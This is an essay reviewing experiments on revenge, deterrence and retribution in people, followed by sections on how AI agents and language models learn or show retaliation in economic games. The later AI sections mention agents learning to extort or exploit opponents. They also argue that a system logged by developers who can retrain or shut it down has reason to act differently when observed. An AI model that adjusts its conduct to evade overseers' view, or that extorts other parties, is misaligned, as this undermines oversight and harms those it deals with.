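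Krasnow and colleagues then repeated the simulations with agents that couldn't remember who had punished them, so punishment had no effect on anyone's later behavior. The average tendency to punish across all conditions fell from 7.9 to 1.4 percent, and in most conditions it disappeared. This shows that punishment can benefit the punisher through deterrence, even when others in the group share the benefit, without selection between groups.

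The simulations favored punishers because a single punishment always worked and nobody retaliated, although counter-punishment ruined cooperation in Nikiforakis's experiments.

These models also do little to explain punishment in one-time encounters. The agents had no cue about whether they would meet a free-rider again, so they couldn't have treated strangers differently. Far less punishment evolved when relationships were short and cooperation brought little benefit. If anything, this suggests that agents able to recognize a one-time encounter would seldom punish in one. Nobody has yet run a punishment version of Delton and colleagues' work on generosity, in which agents would evolve under uncertainty about whether they will see the offender again and would have the option to punish him later.

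### Habits from everyday life

Jordan and Rand (2020) argue that people learn to punish in ordinary life, where their reputation is usually at stake, and carry the habit into situations where nobody is watching. If so, the mismatch could be between everyday and anonymous situations, rather than between modern life and the distant past.

One study tested whether reputation influences punishment even in anonymous one-shot games, using a method similar to that of the earlier signaling experiments. A chance to share money makes punishing a weaker sign of trustworthiness, but that should make no difference when nobody will learn what a player did. Yet among several thousand people online, those who had no chance to share punished selfishness more than those who had one. The chance to share also reduced the outrage people reported. In anonymous games, the difference in punishment was larger among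 less deliberative people, who presumably rely more on habit. It was not larger among them when their reputation really was at stake.

This is some of the best evidence that people carry any habit over into anonymous encounters. Strong reciprocity doesn't obviously explain why having a chance to be generous would make people less inclined to punish selfishness. Participants seem to have responded to how much punishing would have helped their reputation if others had been watching. But they were third parties, and the reputation at stake was for trustworthiness, so the result doesn't show that victims carry over a habit of deterring people.

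Punishment of strangers in anonymous one-time games doesn't show that natural selection produced the habit. A child who grows up among people who remember what he does could learn it in a few years. If so, adults who have spent much of their lives in anonymous dealings should punish less in these games than people from small communities, whereas an evolved tendency should vary less with experience.

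### Can the mismatch hypothesis be wrong?

The mismatch hypothesis becomes untestable if its defenders call a punishment a misfire whenever it can't deter. Like McCullough and colleagues, Krasnow and Delton would instead examine the design of the psychology, by testing whether punishment depends on conditions that would have affected its value in the past. The conditions they name are the punisher's strength and allies, the chance that the offender will offend again, the effect on the punisher's reputation, and the offender's worth as a future partner.

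These are good tests of tuning in general, but they test the mismatch hypothesis only if its defenders say in advance which information an evolved mind should be able to use. A written assurance of anonymity is plainly new, but our ancestors also met strangers with foreign accents who were about to leave on long journeys. Delton and colleagues themselves list accents and distance from home among the cues our ancestors could have used to judge how likely they were to meet someone again.

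An experiment should therefore have victims meet the offender in person and learn, from cues our ancestors would also have had, whether he is leaving for good or staying. Punishing him would have to be equally easy and safe in both cases, with nobody watching. If victims punished the departing stranger just as much, and the experimenters had ruled out a ceiling on their anger, the novelty of the cues could no longer explain the result. Defenders of the deterrence account could still say that our ancestors almost never met people they would not see again. Delton and colleagues suspect that one-time encounters made up about 1 percent of the total. Evidence that hunter-gatherers often had important dealings with passing strangers would count against that historical claim.

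Such a result wouldn't confirm strong reciprocity, because an indiscriminate habit of retaliating would also produce it. To test whether people punish for the sake of their group, experimenters would have to ensure that the victim never meets the offender again, and vary whether the offender goes on to deal with the victim's group or with nobody. Strong reciprocity predicts more punishment when the offender will deal with the group.

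O'Gorman and colleagues' investment club study included something close to this comparison. In two versions, the participant would not meet the cheat again, but the other members would still meet him in only one of them. The students wanted to punish him about equally in both. This is weak evidence because their anger was near the maximum, but they showed no more concern for deterring him on their friends' behalf than on their own.

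## What people are trying to achieve when they punish

In the investment club study, students wanted to punish the cheat about as much whether or not they or their friends would see him again, so they may not have been thinking about deterrence. Asking people why they punish doesn't reveal their motive, because most people agree with every common justification for punishment and may not know which one motivates them. Psychologists have therefore varied the offence and looked at how people change the penalty. Penalties meant to give offenders what they deserve should depend on how bad the crime was, while penalties meant to deter should depend on how often such crimes go undetected and how many people will hear of the sentence.

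Many of these experiments ask people to sentence a stranger for a crime against someone else, so they are only indirect evidence about revenge.

### Seriousness and deterrence

*Why Do We Punish?* (Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson, 2002) reports three studies in which about 1,000 Princeton students each read about one crime and recommended a punishment. The researchers varied how much punishment the criminal deserved. In some versions, he either embezzled money or illegally dumped toxic waste. In others, he always embezzled, either to help his company's underpaid overseas workers or to pay for gambling and a lavish lifestyle. The researchers independently varied either how easy the crime was to detect or how likely the sentence was to attract publicity.

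In the first study, students rated the right punishment at 4.1 out of 7 for the less deserving criminals and 5.4 for the more deserving ones. These ratings correspond to prison sentences of several months and slightly more than a year. A low detection rate or high publicity raised the ratings by only about 0.1, which was not significant.

In the second study, the students noticed the information about deterrence, rating the expected publicity at 5.4 in the high-publicity cases and 2.3 in the others, but their sentences again depended only on what the criminal deserved. Ninety-six of them then sentenced him twice more, once aiming to give him what he deserved and once aiming to deter. Their average sentence was 3.7 with the first aim, almost the same as their original 3.8, and 4.8 with the second, regardless of how easy the crime was to detect. They seem to have understood deterrence as a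 reason for harsher punishment in general.

The students did want to prevent crime. In the third study, they thought a company should put more resources into preventing future embezzlement (5.5 out of 7) than into catching the embezzler (4.2). Yet the chance of detection made no difference to the sentence they gave him. Carlsmith and colleagues suggest that people may think about deterrence when they consider policy, and about what the offender deserves when they judge an individual case. *On Justifying Punishment* (Carlsmith, 2008) reports two later studies with nationally representative samples, in which people supported laws based on deterrence in the abstract but rejected the consequences of those laws.

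These results are strong evidence that people don't set sentences to deter crime, but weaker evidence about revenge. Publicity resembles an audience, but the public would see a court punish the criminal, so the student would gain no reputation from it. Even a person whose anger was tuned to protect himself would have no reason to respond to the publicity.

The likelihood that an offender will reoffend is a better test, because it is one of the cues specific deterrence depends on. *Incapacitation and Just Deserts as Motives for Punishment* (2000), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, found that sentences rose with the seriousness of the offence but did not depend on whether the offender was likely to commit similar offences. This conflicts with the finding that Americans and Mentawai horticulturalists wanted higher penalties for repeat offenders. A criminal record may make an offender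 seem guiltier as well as more dangerous, which would explain why people respond more to a record than to a prediction of reoffending.

### When offenders seldom get caught

Suppose a thief gains $100 from each theft and gets caught one time in five. A fine deters him only if it exceeds $500, because on average he pays a fifth of it per theft. If he gets caught one time in a hundred, the fine must exceed $10,000. In general, the penalty must exceed g/p, where g is the gain from the offence and p is the chance of punishment. This is a central idea in the economic theory of optimal deterrence.

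Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (1999), in *Do People Want Optimal Deterrence?*, tested whether ordinary people follow the economic rule. They gave 699 people eligible for jury service in Phoenix three cases in which a company had recklessly injured someone and already owed the victim $200,000 in compensation. The participants decided how much more the company should pay as punishment. The case descriptions included the chance that a company in such a situation ends up compensating the victim. Under the rule, the total payment should be $200,000 divided by that chance.

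| How often companies pay | Punitive award under the rule | Average award |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | $800,000 | $1,012,069 |
| 1 in 10 | $1,800,000 | $973,268 |
| 1 in 100 | $19,800,000 | $893,769 |

The averages are based on the logarithms of the awards, so that a few enormous ones don't dominate. The chance of payment had no significant effect on the awards, even though it was the only number that changed between versions and the participants' instructions named deterrence as one of the two purposes of punitive damages. The small differences between the averages run in the opposite direction from what deterrence would require.

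People might ignore this chance because they don't see its relevance, or because they think it shouldn't matter. Schkade and colleagues asked 84 law students at the University of Chicago directly about the principle, which first-year courses there teach. Three-quarters rejected a proposal to raise tax penalties in Utah to make up for a shortage of tax agents there, and 84 percent disagreed with a judge who cancelled punitive damages because the victim had been certain to sue and win. Schkade and colleagues acknowledge that some students may have objected to treating people in Utah differently from people in California, but that can't explain why they disagreed with the judge.

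Baron and Ritov (2009), in *The Role of Probability of Detection in Judgments of Punishment*, found a larger role for deterrence in nine experiments, one of them with Israeli judges. When participants saw cases separately, they showed almost no sign of considering the chance of detection. When they saw cases with different chances side by side, a substantial minority took it into account. Some people thought doing so would be unfair, but more thought it relevant because of the need to deter. Baron and Ritov conclude that people often ignore the chance of detection because they don't think much about the indirect effects of a penalty, and only partly because they are committed to desert.

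Whether people adjust punishment to the chance of capture may also depend on the kind of crime. *When does the chance of getting caught matter?*, from the University of Waterloo, reports five experiments in which people recommended harsher punishments for property crimes when the offender was less likely to get caught. They did so even when they imagined themselves as the victim, though they adjusted the punishment less than economic models prescribe. For bodily harm, the chance of capture made no difference. This fits poorly with the idea that the adjustment is an evolved part of revenge, since bodily harm is surely as old a problem as theft and often a worse one. Property crimes may instead prompt people to reason about costs and benefits because the losses are measured in money.

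On the other hand, natural selection is unlikely to have built the economic rule into revenge. A state can impose a huge fine on the one thief it catches, but a victim who tried to punish one thief for a hundred thefts would risk a dangerous counterattack. People's indifference to the chance of detection therefore shows that they don't punish as an efficient state would, but it is weaker evidence about whether they punish as a prudent victim would.

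### Punishment that can teach nothing

Philosophers separate desert from deterrence by imagining cases where only one of them is at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* describes a criminal who will not commit another serious crime. He regularly goes to a prison to be filmed in prison clothes and spends the rest of his time relaxing on a tropical island. As long as the secret is kept, the film deters other people as well as a real sentence would, yet many people feel there is still some reason to punish him.

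Experiments had mostly neglected the reverse case, hidden punishment, so their participants might have been paying to send the offender a message, such as disapproval, rather than to give him what he deserved. Nadelhoffer, Heshmati and colleagues call this problem the communication confound in *Folk Retributivism and the Communication Confound*.

Crockett and colleagues removed the confound in an experiment with real money. Their game had three anonymous players: a punisher, a bystander and a trustee.

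1. The punisher and the bystander could each entrust 5 Swiss francs to the trustee. The experimenters multiplied whatever they sent by a number between 2 and 6.
2. The trustee returned none, a quarter or half of one player's money. A computer decided how much the other player got back.
3. The punisher received another 5 francs and could spend any of it to reduce the trustee's earnings by twice as much.

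The punisher was a victim if the trustee had decided how much to return to the punisher, and a third party if the trustee had decided how much to return to the bystander. Three people took part in both cases, so victims and third parties had the same number of others present, unlike in earlier comparisons.

In the open condition, the trustee received a letter stating whether the punisher had reduced his payment and by how much. In the hidden condition, he received no such letter. He also never learned how much he had received from the others' transfers or how much the computer had returned, so he couldn't tell from his final payment whether anyone had punished him. The 111 punishers, all men, had to pass a quiz on these rules. Each then played 54 games with different partners, and the experimenters paid out one randomly chosen game.

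The men spent more on punishing trustees who had returned nothing than on those who had returned a fair share, even though the trustees would never know they had been punished. The table shows how strongly the men's spending depended on the amount returned, measured by Cohen's d. Researchers usually call a d of 0.5 a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Punisher | Open punishment | Hidden punishment |
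|---|---|---|
| Victim | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Third party | 0.70 | 0.47 |

These figures measure how consistently the men responded to unfairness, not how many francs they spent. They therefore don't mean that three-quarters of a victim's punishment is retributive. (The smallest effect, for third parties in the hidden condition, narrowly missed statistical significance, but the effect on whether third parties punished at all was significant.)

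The men might have been trying to reduce the trustee's lead over them. To check this, Crockett and colleagues included games in which the computer decided both returns. Victims spent significantly less on hidden punishment when the computer decided, especially if they had got nothing back. Third parties also spent less in these games, but only when the return was zero. Envy or spite may explain some of the punishment, but not the part that depended on intention.

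Victims were also more likely to punish, and spent more on it, when the trustee would find out, particularly if he had returned nothing. Knowing that he would find out increased punishment of unfairness no more among third parties than among victims. But when punishment was hidden, victims punished deliberate selfishness more than third parties did. Losing money seems to strengthen a person's desire to hurt the offender more than the desire to send him a message.

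Afterwards, the men rated their own motives on a five-point scale, giving deterrence an average of 3.06 and retribution 1.75. Men who rated deterrence higher spent more on open punishment relative to hidden punishment (a correlation of 0.42). Ratings of retribution had almost no correlation with how much the men spent on hidden punishment of intentional selfishness (0.02). The men may have been reluctant to admit to retribution, or unaware of it. The experiment could also have missed a moderate relationship, because the significance levels imply that these correlations come from only about 45 men.

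Hidden punishment shows that people have a motive to hurt cheats that doesn't depend on teaching them anything. Why the men spent more on open punishment is less clear. Crockett and colleagues note that they may have wanted to deter the trustee, or to hurt his feelings as well as his earnings. Molnar and colleagues found that people want to explain a punishment even apart from any wish to improve the offender, which adds to the doubt.

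People's belief that messages deter is a further complication. In *Punishment: Incentive or Communication?*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues found that people expect a punishment that communicates without imposing a loss on the offender to work as well as one that imposes a loss. Someone who believed this and wanted only to deter would send the message and keep his money. Crockett's punishers couldn't do this, because the trustee could learn of their disapproval only through a loss. An experiment in which people could buy the loss and the message separately would show how much they value each.

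The mismatch hypothesis is a weaker defence of a deterrent function when the punishment is hidden, because secret revenge is not new. People could always spoil a rival's food stores or spread rumors about him. If secret revenge brought its users nothing, natural selection should have reduced the taste for it. But it can weaken a rival, and it is safer than open revenge because a man who doesn't know who harmed him can't easily hit back. Crockett and colleagues point out that in most evolutionary models, punishment works by making cheats less successful and so less numerous, whether or not they know why. The taste for hidden punishment could therefore have evolved to weaken rivals, as Sell thinks hatred did.

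### Children's motives

Children have had less time than adults to learn how punishment affects a reputation, or theories about what it is for. *Moral Duty and Equalisation Concerns Motivate Children's Third-Party Punishment* (Arini, Wiggs and Kenward, 2021) reports two experiments with 152 British children aged 5 to 11. The children refereed a computer game in which some players shared gems unfairly or refused to protect a teammate under attack. They could fine or ban these players without losing anything themselves.

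An audience did not make the children punish more severely. They tended to fine unfair players instead of banning them, probably because a fine made the players more equal. Most didn't enjoy punishing, and those who believed the punishment was real were more likely to report no enjoyment than those who thought it was pretend.

Arini and colleagues conclude that retribution is not a plausible motive for this behavior, and that the children probably punished to deter or because they felt they ought to. This conclusion assumes that retribution is something people enjoy. If retribution means punishing because the offender deserves it, a child who punishes reluctantly out of duty may be acting on that motive. The lack of an audience effect is more informative, because it suggests that the effect Kurzban and colleagues found in adult bystanders may come from experience. It may also matter that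 the children gave up nothing to punish, so punishing would have shown an audience little about them.

### Why a stubborn urge can deter

People who punish in anger, without weighing the consequences, can deter better than people who calculate. In the theft game that Claessens and colleagues used, a thief gains 20 pence but loses 30 if the victim is angry enough to pay 10 to punish him.

Suppose the victim punishes with probability q. The thief then expects to gain 20 − 30q pence, which is negative if q is above two-thirds. A thief who knows that q is this high will leave the victim alone, and the victim will lose neither the 20 pence nor the 10.

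The argument has two conditions. The thief has to know about the victim's temper, so it can't protect anyone from a complete stranger. The victim's anger also has to hold in the situations a thief would choose. If victims gave up whenever retaliation looked too risky, thieves would wait for those moments. If victims gave up on offenders who seemed unable to learn, thieves would benefit from seeming incorrigible. So a motive that evolved to deter might not depend on whether a particular offender is likely to reform. This could also explain hidden punishment, since people might feel the urge to punish even when the offender won't learn from it.

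Two people who both keep retaliating can ruin each other, as some of Dreber's pairs did, so it helps if something can end the urge to retaliate. Full compensation can end it without encouraging more thefts if the thief has to pay, but an easy apology can't.

The urge to punish responds to audiences, which seems hard to reconcile with the idea that it ignores consequences. A victim who retaliates only in front of witnesses gives thieves a reason to rob him in private. Suppose he punishes 95 percent of the thefts that others see but only 40 percent of those they don't. An unseen theft then gains the thief 20 − 0.4 × 30 = 8 pence on average. If the victim instead punishes 70 percent of unseen thefts, the thief loses a penny on average. So the urge can respond to audiences and still be stubborn only if private retaliation is frequent and severe enough to make offences unprofitable. Retaliation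 can then increase further in front of witnesses, because they are also people to deter.

The evidence fits this pattern better for victims than for bystanders. In Abbink's ultimatum game, responders rejected many offers even when proposers would never find out, and rejected more when proposers would. Crockett's victims also punished in secret, and punished more when they did it openly. Kurzban's anonymous bystanders took away less than the cheat had gained, so cheating in front of them was still profitable. We would expect this difference if stubbornness evolved to protect the person who has it. The argument should apply in relationships where the offender knows the victim's temper, but no experiment has measured whether victims' private retaliation is enough to make offences unprofitable there.

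Holbrook and colleagues' view suggests a simpler explanation, in which the urge to punish doesn't depend on having an audience, but people act on it more when others are watching because of a general concern for their reputation. *Testing the Intuitive Retributivism Dual Process Model* describes a related account, in which people quickly want retribution for a crime, and deterrence matters only if slower thinking overrides that desire. Baron and Ritov's results are consistent with this, since people in one experiment paid more attention to detection after a question about deterrent effects.

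### Three meanings of "tuned to deter"

The claim that revenge is tuned to deter can mean that the motive exists because it deterred, that its strength responds to cues about deterrence, or that it produces the best amount of punishment for deterring. Evidence against one of these may not count against the others.

The motive experiments provide little evidence about whether revenge exists because it deterred wrongdoing. Someone who wants to punish a cheat secretly may have inherited that desire from ancestors whose desire for revenge deterred their enemies. Hidden punishment would be strong evidence against this origin only if secret revenge was common in the past and had no other benefit.

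The data partly support the claim that the strength of the motive responds to cues. People punish more when the offender will know about it, and adult bystanders punish more when others will know who punished. They respond much less to how much harm a punishment would prevent. The sentences people chose did not depend on how widely the sentence would be publicised or how likely the offender was to reoffend, and the chance of detection mattered only for some crimes or when people compared cases. People seem to be more concerned with what others will think of the punisher, and with making the offender understand, than with estimating future offences.

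The evidence counts against the claim about the amount. Jurors gave nearly the same awards when the chance of payment differed by a factor of 20, and even the people who adjusted for detection in the Waterloo experiments adjusted too little. However, those studies compared punishments with the amount that would be best for society. The best amount for an avenger may be much smaller, because he bears the expense and danger himself while others share the protection. To test whether victims choose the amount that is best for them, researchers would have to measure how much expense and danger each additional unit of punishment brings them and how much future harm it spares them. Dreber's punishers lost more by punishing than they gained, which suggests that people can also fail to choose the best amount for themselves.

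## How AI systems could learn to retaliate

AI systems have no evolutionary history, so if they retaliate in response to the same cues as people, the tuning must come from training. They could imitate what people have written about revenge, learn to behave like helpful assistants, or learn from their own rewards in repeated games. Many systems go through more than one of these kinds of training, but the predictions are clearest for each kind on its own.

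### What each kind of training predicts

A language model first learns to predict the next word in human writing. To predict how a story about an insult continues, it has to learn when characters retaliate and when they let the insult go. If characters retaliate more often in front of a crowd, the model will probably do the same when it plays a similar role, even if it gains nothing by retaliating.

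However, people's writing doesn't always match their behavior. Revenge stories emphasize telling the villain why he is dying, so a model may give acknowledgment more weight than real avengers do. It may also exaggerate how readily bystanders punish, since people misjudge how angry they would be. And human writing includes game theory textbooks, in which paying to punish a stranger in a one-time game is a waste of money. The same model could therefore retaliate under one prompt and decide under another that retaliation isn't worth the money.

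Developers usually then train the model to give answers that people rate as helpful and harmless. Few raters would reward spite, so this training may suppress retaliation whatever the cues. It may also replace retaliation with a stated rule of fairness, such as fining anyone who takes more than half. A model that followed such a rule would respond to the size of the offence and ignore the audience, future interactions and the offender's understanding. A purely retributive motive would produce the same pattern, so the pattern alone couldn't show that the model had one.

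In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that brought it reward. If retaliation makes other players treat the system better later, it can learn to retaliate without any concept of what offenders deserve. But it has to meet those players again, and they have to remember what happened and recognize the system. If word spreads, the system can learn to retaliate because onlookers treat it better, even if it never meets the original offender again.

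| Training | Who will know | Whether the parties will meet again | Whether the offender understands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating human text | More retaliation in front of witnesses, if the text has this pattern | Depends on whether the prompt resembles a story or a textbook problem | Large effect |
| Assistant training | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect, or quick acceptance of any apology |
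| Reinforcement learning in repeated play | More retaliation only if the witnesses will deal with the system later | More retaliation, except near a known end | Matters only if signs of understanding predicted better behavior during training |

### Retaliation learned from payoffs alone

In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) give the clearest demonstration that retaliation needs no motive beyond reward. They simulated 2,500 learners playing endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemmas with each other. A player who cooperates loses c, and the partner gains b. Each learner cooperates with probability p after its partner cooperates and with probability q after its partner defects, so r = p − q measures how strongly it responds to the partner's last move.

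If a player cooperates a little more often, he loses c with each additional act of cooperation but makes his partner's cooperation, which is worth b to him, more likely by r. He therefore gains from cooperating only if the partner's r is above c/b, which was one half in the main simulations. Against a partner who cooperates 90 percent of the time after cooperation and 60 percent after defection, r is 0.3, so the player does better by defecting. If the partner cooperates only 20 percent of the time after defection, r is 0.7 and the player does better by cooperating.

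Each learner repeatedly adjusted its traits in the direction that raised its own payoff fastest. When all the learners learned at the same rate, they ended up always defecting. When their rates varied, they came to cooperate almost always after cooperation and about half the time after defection. In both cases, the learners first stopped forgiving defection. With varied rates, however, the slow learners were still returning cooperation at that point, which made cooperating worthwhile for the rest.

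At the cooperative outcome, r equals c/b, the point at which defecting stops being advantageous. Payoffs alone had therefore tuned retaliation to the level needed to deter defection. People who recommend punishments for crimes seldom manage to tune them this way.

The same arithmetic shows why memory and future meetings matter. A partner who can't remember the last move has an r of zero, so cooperating with him always loses c. If the game continues only with probability w, the return on cooperating falls to w × b × r. With b = 2, c = 1 and w = 0.4, cooperating returns 0.8, which is less than c, even against a partner who retaliates every time.

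Earlier learning programs usually kept defecting in this game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that researchers were surprised when programs that took account of their opponents' learning rediscovered tit-for-tat. Later programs discovered extortion, which gives the opponent an incentive to cooperate on unfavorable terms.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found that extortion can lead to cooperation. Their agents played 100-round games, half against another learner and half against simple programs with fixed habits. The agents did not know which kind of partner they had, so they had to adapt to its moves during the game. A partner can extort an agent that adapts in this way, and a new agent trained against an adaptive one learned to do so. When two extortionists then played each other, each pushed the other toward cooperation.

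Agents ended in mutual defection when labels told them from the start what kind of partner they had, and also when they trained only against another learner. The result with labels need not contradict the idea that retaliation requires recognition, because the labels described a partner's type or habits, not what it had done to the agent before. With that information, agents didn't need to learn from the partner's moves. Within one long game, an agent can retaliate against a partner it can't identify, as long as it remembers the earlier rounds.

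Reinforcement learning can also leave a system unable to protect itself. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), two language models trained by ordinary methods in a repeated prisoner's dilemma both ended up defecting, and each earned 1 point per round. A model trained to influence its opponent's learning earned 3.96 points per round, while the opponent earned 0.1. The opponent could have earned at least 1 by always defecting.

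### Punishment that costs the punisher

Punishment that also harms the punisher is harder to learn than defecting back, and the best-known early experiment gave agents extra points for it. *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2021) trained populations of 12 agents to gather berries in a simulated world. One kind of berry was poisonous, but the harm came so long after eating it that agents couldn't learn to avoid it from experience alone. In some versions, eating this berry also marked the agent with a color that only the others could see. An agent could fire a beam that took 20 points from itself and 35 from its target. If the target was marked, the shooter also received 35 points, for a net gain of 15.

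The agents first learned not to shoot unmarked players, and learned this fastest in the version without marks, where shooting was never rewarded. In the versions with marks, they became better at hitting marked players and then learned to avoid the forbidden berry. Populations that punished more early in training spent less time poisoned later (a correlation of −0.79 when only the poisonous berry was forbidden). Forbidding a harmless berry as well gave the agents more practice at punishing, and they learned to avoid the poisonous berry faster.

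Punishment therefore did deter, but the agents punished to earn the 15 points, whether or not it deterred anyone. Köster and colleagues also stopped some agents' learning and put each one in an empty room with only a marked player, and the agents still shot that player. This resembles the mismatch hypothesis, since a habit rewarded in training persisted where there was no audience and no future. But the 15-point reward had never depended on an audience or a future, so the agents had no reason to learn to respond to either.

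Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, varied the size of the bounty for punishing defectors. Their populations of five agents played prisoner's dilemmas in pairs for ten rounds at a time. An agent lost 10 points when it punished another, and its target lost 3, but punishing a defector earned a bounty of either 12 or 7 points. When the bounty was 12 points, a net gain of 2 for the punisher, every population learned to cooperate. When it was 7, a net loss of 3, none learned to punish, even when punishing defectors improved an agent's reputation and agents could choose partners by reputation.

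The result may be partly due to what the agents could observe. When victims did the punishing, an agent deciding whether to cooperate saw only its own last move and its partner's. It couldn't tell whether its partner had punished anyone, so punishing gave an agent no personal protection. Even with the smaller bounty, an agent also lost 3 points to take 3 away from another, a much worse rate than people usually get in experiments. The result shows that a good reputation doesn't automatically make punishment worthwhile, but it leaves open whether agents can learn to deter when others know who punishes.

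Designers can also build the tuning in. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, found that most standard learning methods failed to make good use of an option to punish. Their own agents follow a formula that sets larger penalties for worse defections and makes punishment less likely the more often it has failed to reduce defection. If it failed in four of the past ten periods, the agent punishes the next defection with a probability of 0.6.

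This adjustment makes punishment depend on whether the offender can learn. It made little difference against offenders who could. In one game, agents earned a total of 24.63 points with it and 24.62 when they always punished defections. It helped against programs that defected whatever happened, because the agent stopped wasting points on punishing them. It also gives other players a reason to seem unable to learn, but the learning opponents in Tang's tests became cooperative instead of exploiting this.

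### Reputation and gossip

*Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with both people and learning agents. Groups of five harvested apples that grew only if someone took time off to clean a river. Both people and agents cleaned much more when everyone could see who was who and how much each had cleaned than when they were anonymous.

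The agents' response came largely from their design. Hughes and colleagues had added a penalty for cleaning less than the group average, about 15 times as heavy as the penalty for cleaning more. The researchers expect that anonymity would not affect other agents known to cooperate in this game, because those agents' motives don't depend on who did what. The experiment also measured contributions rather than punishment.

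Agents can also learn whom to refuse. In *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026), ten agents played a donation game and developed their own way of scoring each other. An agent always helped partners whose score was above −0.3 and refused those below −0.6. Such refusals can deter selfishness, but they also let the agent keep what it would have given up by helping.

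Reputation is hard to learn from because its rewards arrive indirectly. An agent's act affects what one player says about it, which affects how others treat it much later. In *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026), agents trained by standard methods ended up treating everyone alike. Lin and colleagues instead built a learner that models the other players and calculates how the effects of changing its own behavior would spread through their opinions. Among partners with fixed habits, it learned both whom to help and what to say about them, and earned 99 percent of what full cooperation would have earned.

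When each pair could meet only once, this fell to 79 percent. The learner still used reputation to choose whom to help, but it gave the same report about everyone. A person who wanted selfish partners to get what they deserved would have kept reporting them. The learner had apparently varied its reports only because doing so benefited it when it met the same partners again.

Language models can respond to gossip in a game they were not trained to play. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) told eight models to pursue their own long-term interest in a donation game where no pair met twice. Without gossip, six of the models never helped anyone, and the most generous helped 36 percent of the time. When recipients could post comments about donors, the models helped between 60 and 100 percent of the time, and they gradually stopped helping an agent that always refused to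 help. When the game had a known end, models built for step-by-step reasoning mostly refused to help even with gossip, while some ordinary chat models kept helping.

When a donor refused to help, the reasoning models mostly criticized him and the chat models mostly commented neutrally. Assistant training could explain the neutral comments if it suppressed blame. But all eight models had some assistant training, and two of them were the same DeepSeek model with its reasoning mode on and off, so the difference may come from reasoning. A better test would compare one model's responses before and after assistant training.

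### Memory, copies and logs

People who meet again usually remember each other, but a language model may deal with the same customer a hundred times and start each conversation with no record of the last, or an operator may erase the record. Retaliation won't stop an offender who forgets it from offending again, however often the two meet. But if developers train the next version on the conversation, the punishment could change the behavior of a successor that has no memory of it. An experimenter who tells a model that it will meet its partner again should therefore also say what each of them will remember.

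A model may also run as thousands of copies at once. In the earlier example, the victim lost 8 units by retaliating and prevented 4 units of harm at each later meeting. A copy that retaliates and never meets the offender again loses 8 units. If five other copies each meet him once, and he recognizes them as the same model, together they avoid 20 units of harm. Retaliation then benefits the group but not the copy that retaliates, so whether a model learns it depends on whether training rewards that copy for the others' gains. Köster's and Hughes's agents each had a separate network, so those experiments can't show how copies would behave.

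Operators may log everything an AI system does, so it is seldom unobserved. However, the person reading the log is more likely to be a developer who can retrain the system or shut it down than someone who might exploit it next, which gives the system a reason to hold back. If other agents can read the log, the deterrence account predicts more retaliation. Telling a model only that its actions are visible doesn't specify whether developers or other agents can see them. A punishment can also be hidden from its target and still appear in the log.

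An AI system's admission of guilt is also less informative than a person's. The system can admit fault in full and then start the next conversation with no record of it, and its other copies will not have admitted anything. A change to its instructions, its permissions or the model itself would be better evidence that it will behave differently.

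## How language models punish in economic games

Language models punish nearly every offender in some economic games, but in others they hardly punish at all, or they punish the players who contributed most. Because punishment rates depend heavily on the model and the game, any test of whether punishment responds to audiences or future dealings has to start from these baseline rates.

### Bystanders who punish slight unfairness

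*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,159 people with 4,068 simulated participants in an anonymous one-shot game of third-party punishment. Four models played the simulated participants: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and o3-mini, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1. Of these, o3-mini and R1 are built for step-by-step reasoning. The prompts gave each simulated participant the age, gender and psychological test scores of a human participant.

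In each round, two players had earned 30 points together, and one of them proposed a split, from 15–15 to 20–10 in his own favor. The participant had 10 points and could pay a price set for that round, from 0 to 9 points, to wipe out the proposer's earnings. The 60 rounds covered every combination of split and price, with new players each time.

All four models punished more often than people did. The odds of punishing were about 12 times as high for o3-mini as for people, 35 times as high for GPT-3.5 and 45 times as high for R1. If half of the people punished in a given case, o3-mini would punish 92 percent of the time and R1 98 percent.

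People punished more as the split became more unequal. The models punished much more at 16–14 than at 15–15, but their punishment stayed roughly level as splits became more unequal than that. Punishing a 16–14 split takes 16 points from a player who kept one point more than an equal share, leaving him 14 points behind the other player instead of 2 ahead. A wish for equality can't explain this pattern, and neither can a wish to give offenders what they deserve, if worse offences deserve more punishment. The models seem to have applied a rule against taking more than half, regardless of how much more.

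Such a rule would be a crude deterrent. A proposer who expected it would have good reason to split equally, but no reason to choose a slightly unfair split over a more unfair one. If he is as likely to lose everything at 16–14 as at 20–10, he does better to propose 20–10.

The models also gave less weight to the price. Liu and colleagues trained a program to predict each decision, then estimated how much the participant's reported emotion and the price each shifted the prediction toward punishment (positive numbers) or away from it (negative numbers).

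| | Reported emotion | Price |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.19 | −0.29 |
| o3-mini | 0.57 | −0.23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.56 | −0.18 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.44 | −0.09 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.08 | +0.14 |

GPT-3.5 punished more when punishing cost more. Human participants responded to the price more than the models did, even though a point was worth only 0.01 yuan to them and the highest price was about one US cent. A model can't spend its points, so its sensitivity to price is sensitivity to a number in the prompt. Liu and colleagues suggest that the lack of real stakes may make models more rigid.

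### What an emotion report does

Before deciding, participants in this experiment rated how good or bad they felt and how strongly. When Liu and colleagues left the ratings out, both people and models punished less. The ratings had a larger effect on GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and R1 than on people, and about the same effect on o3-mini. Among people, a maths problem answered on the same kind of grid did not raise punishment as much, so the extra task alone does not explain the effect of asking about feelings.

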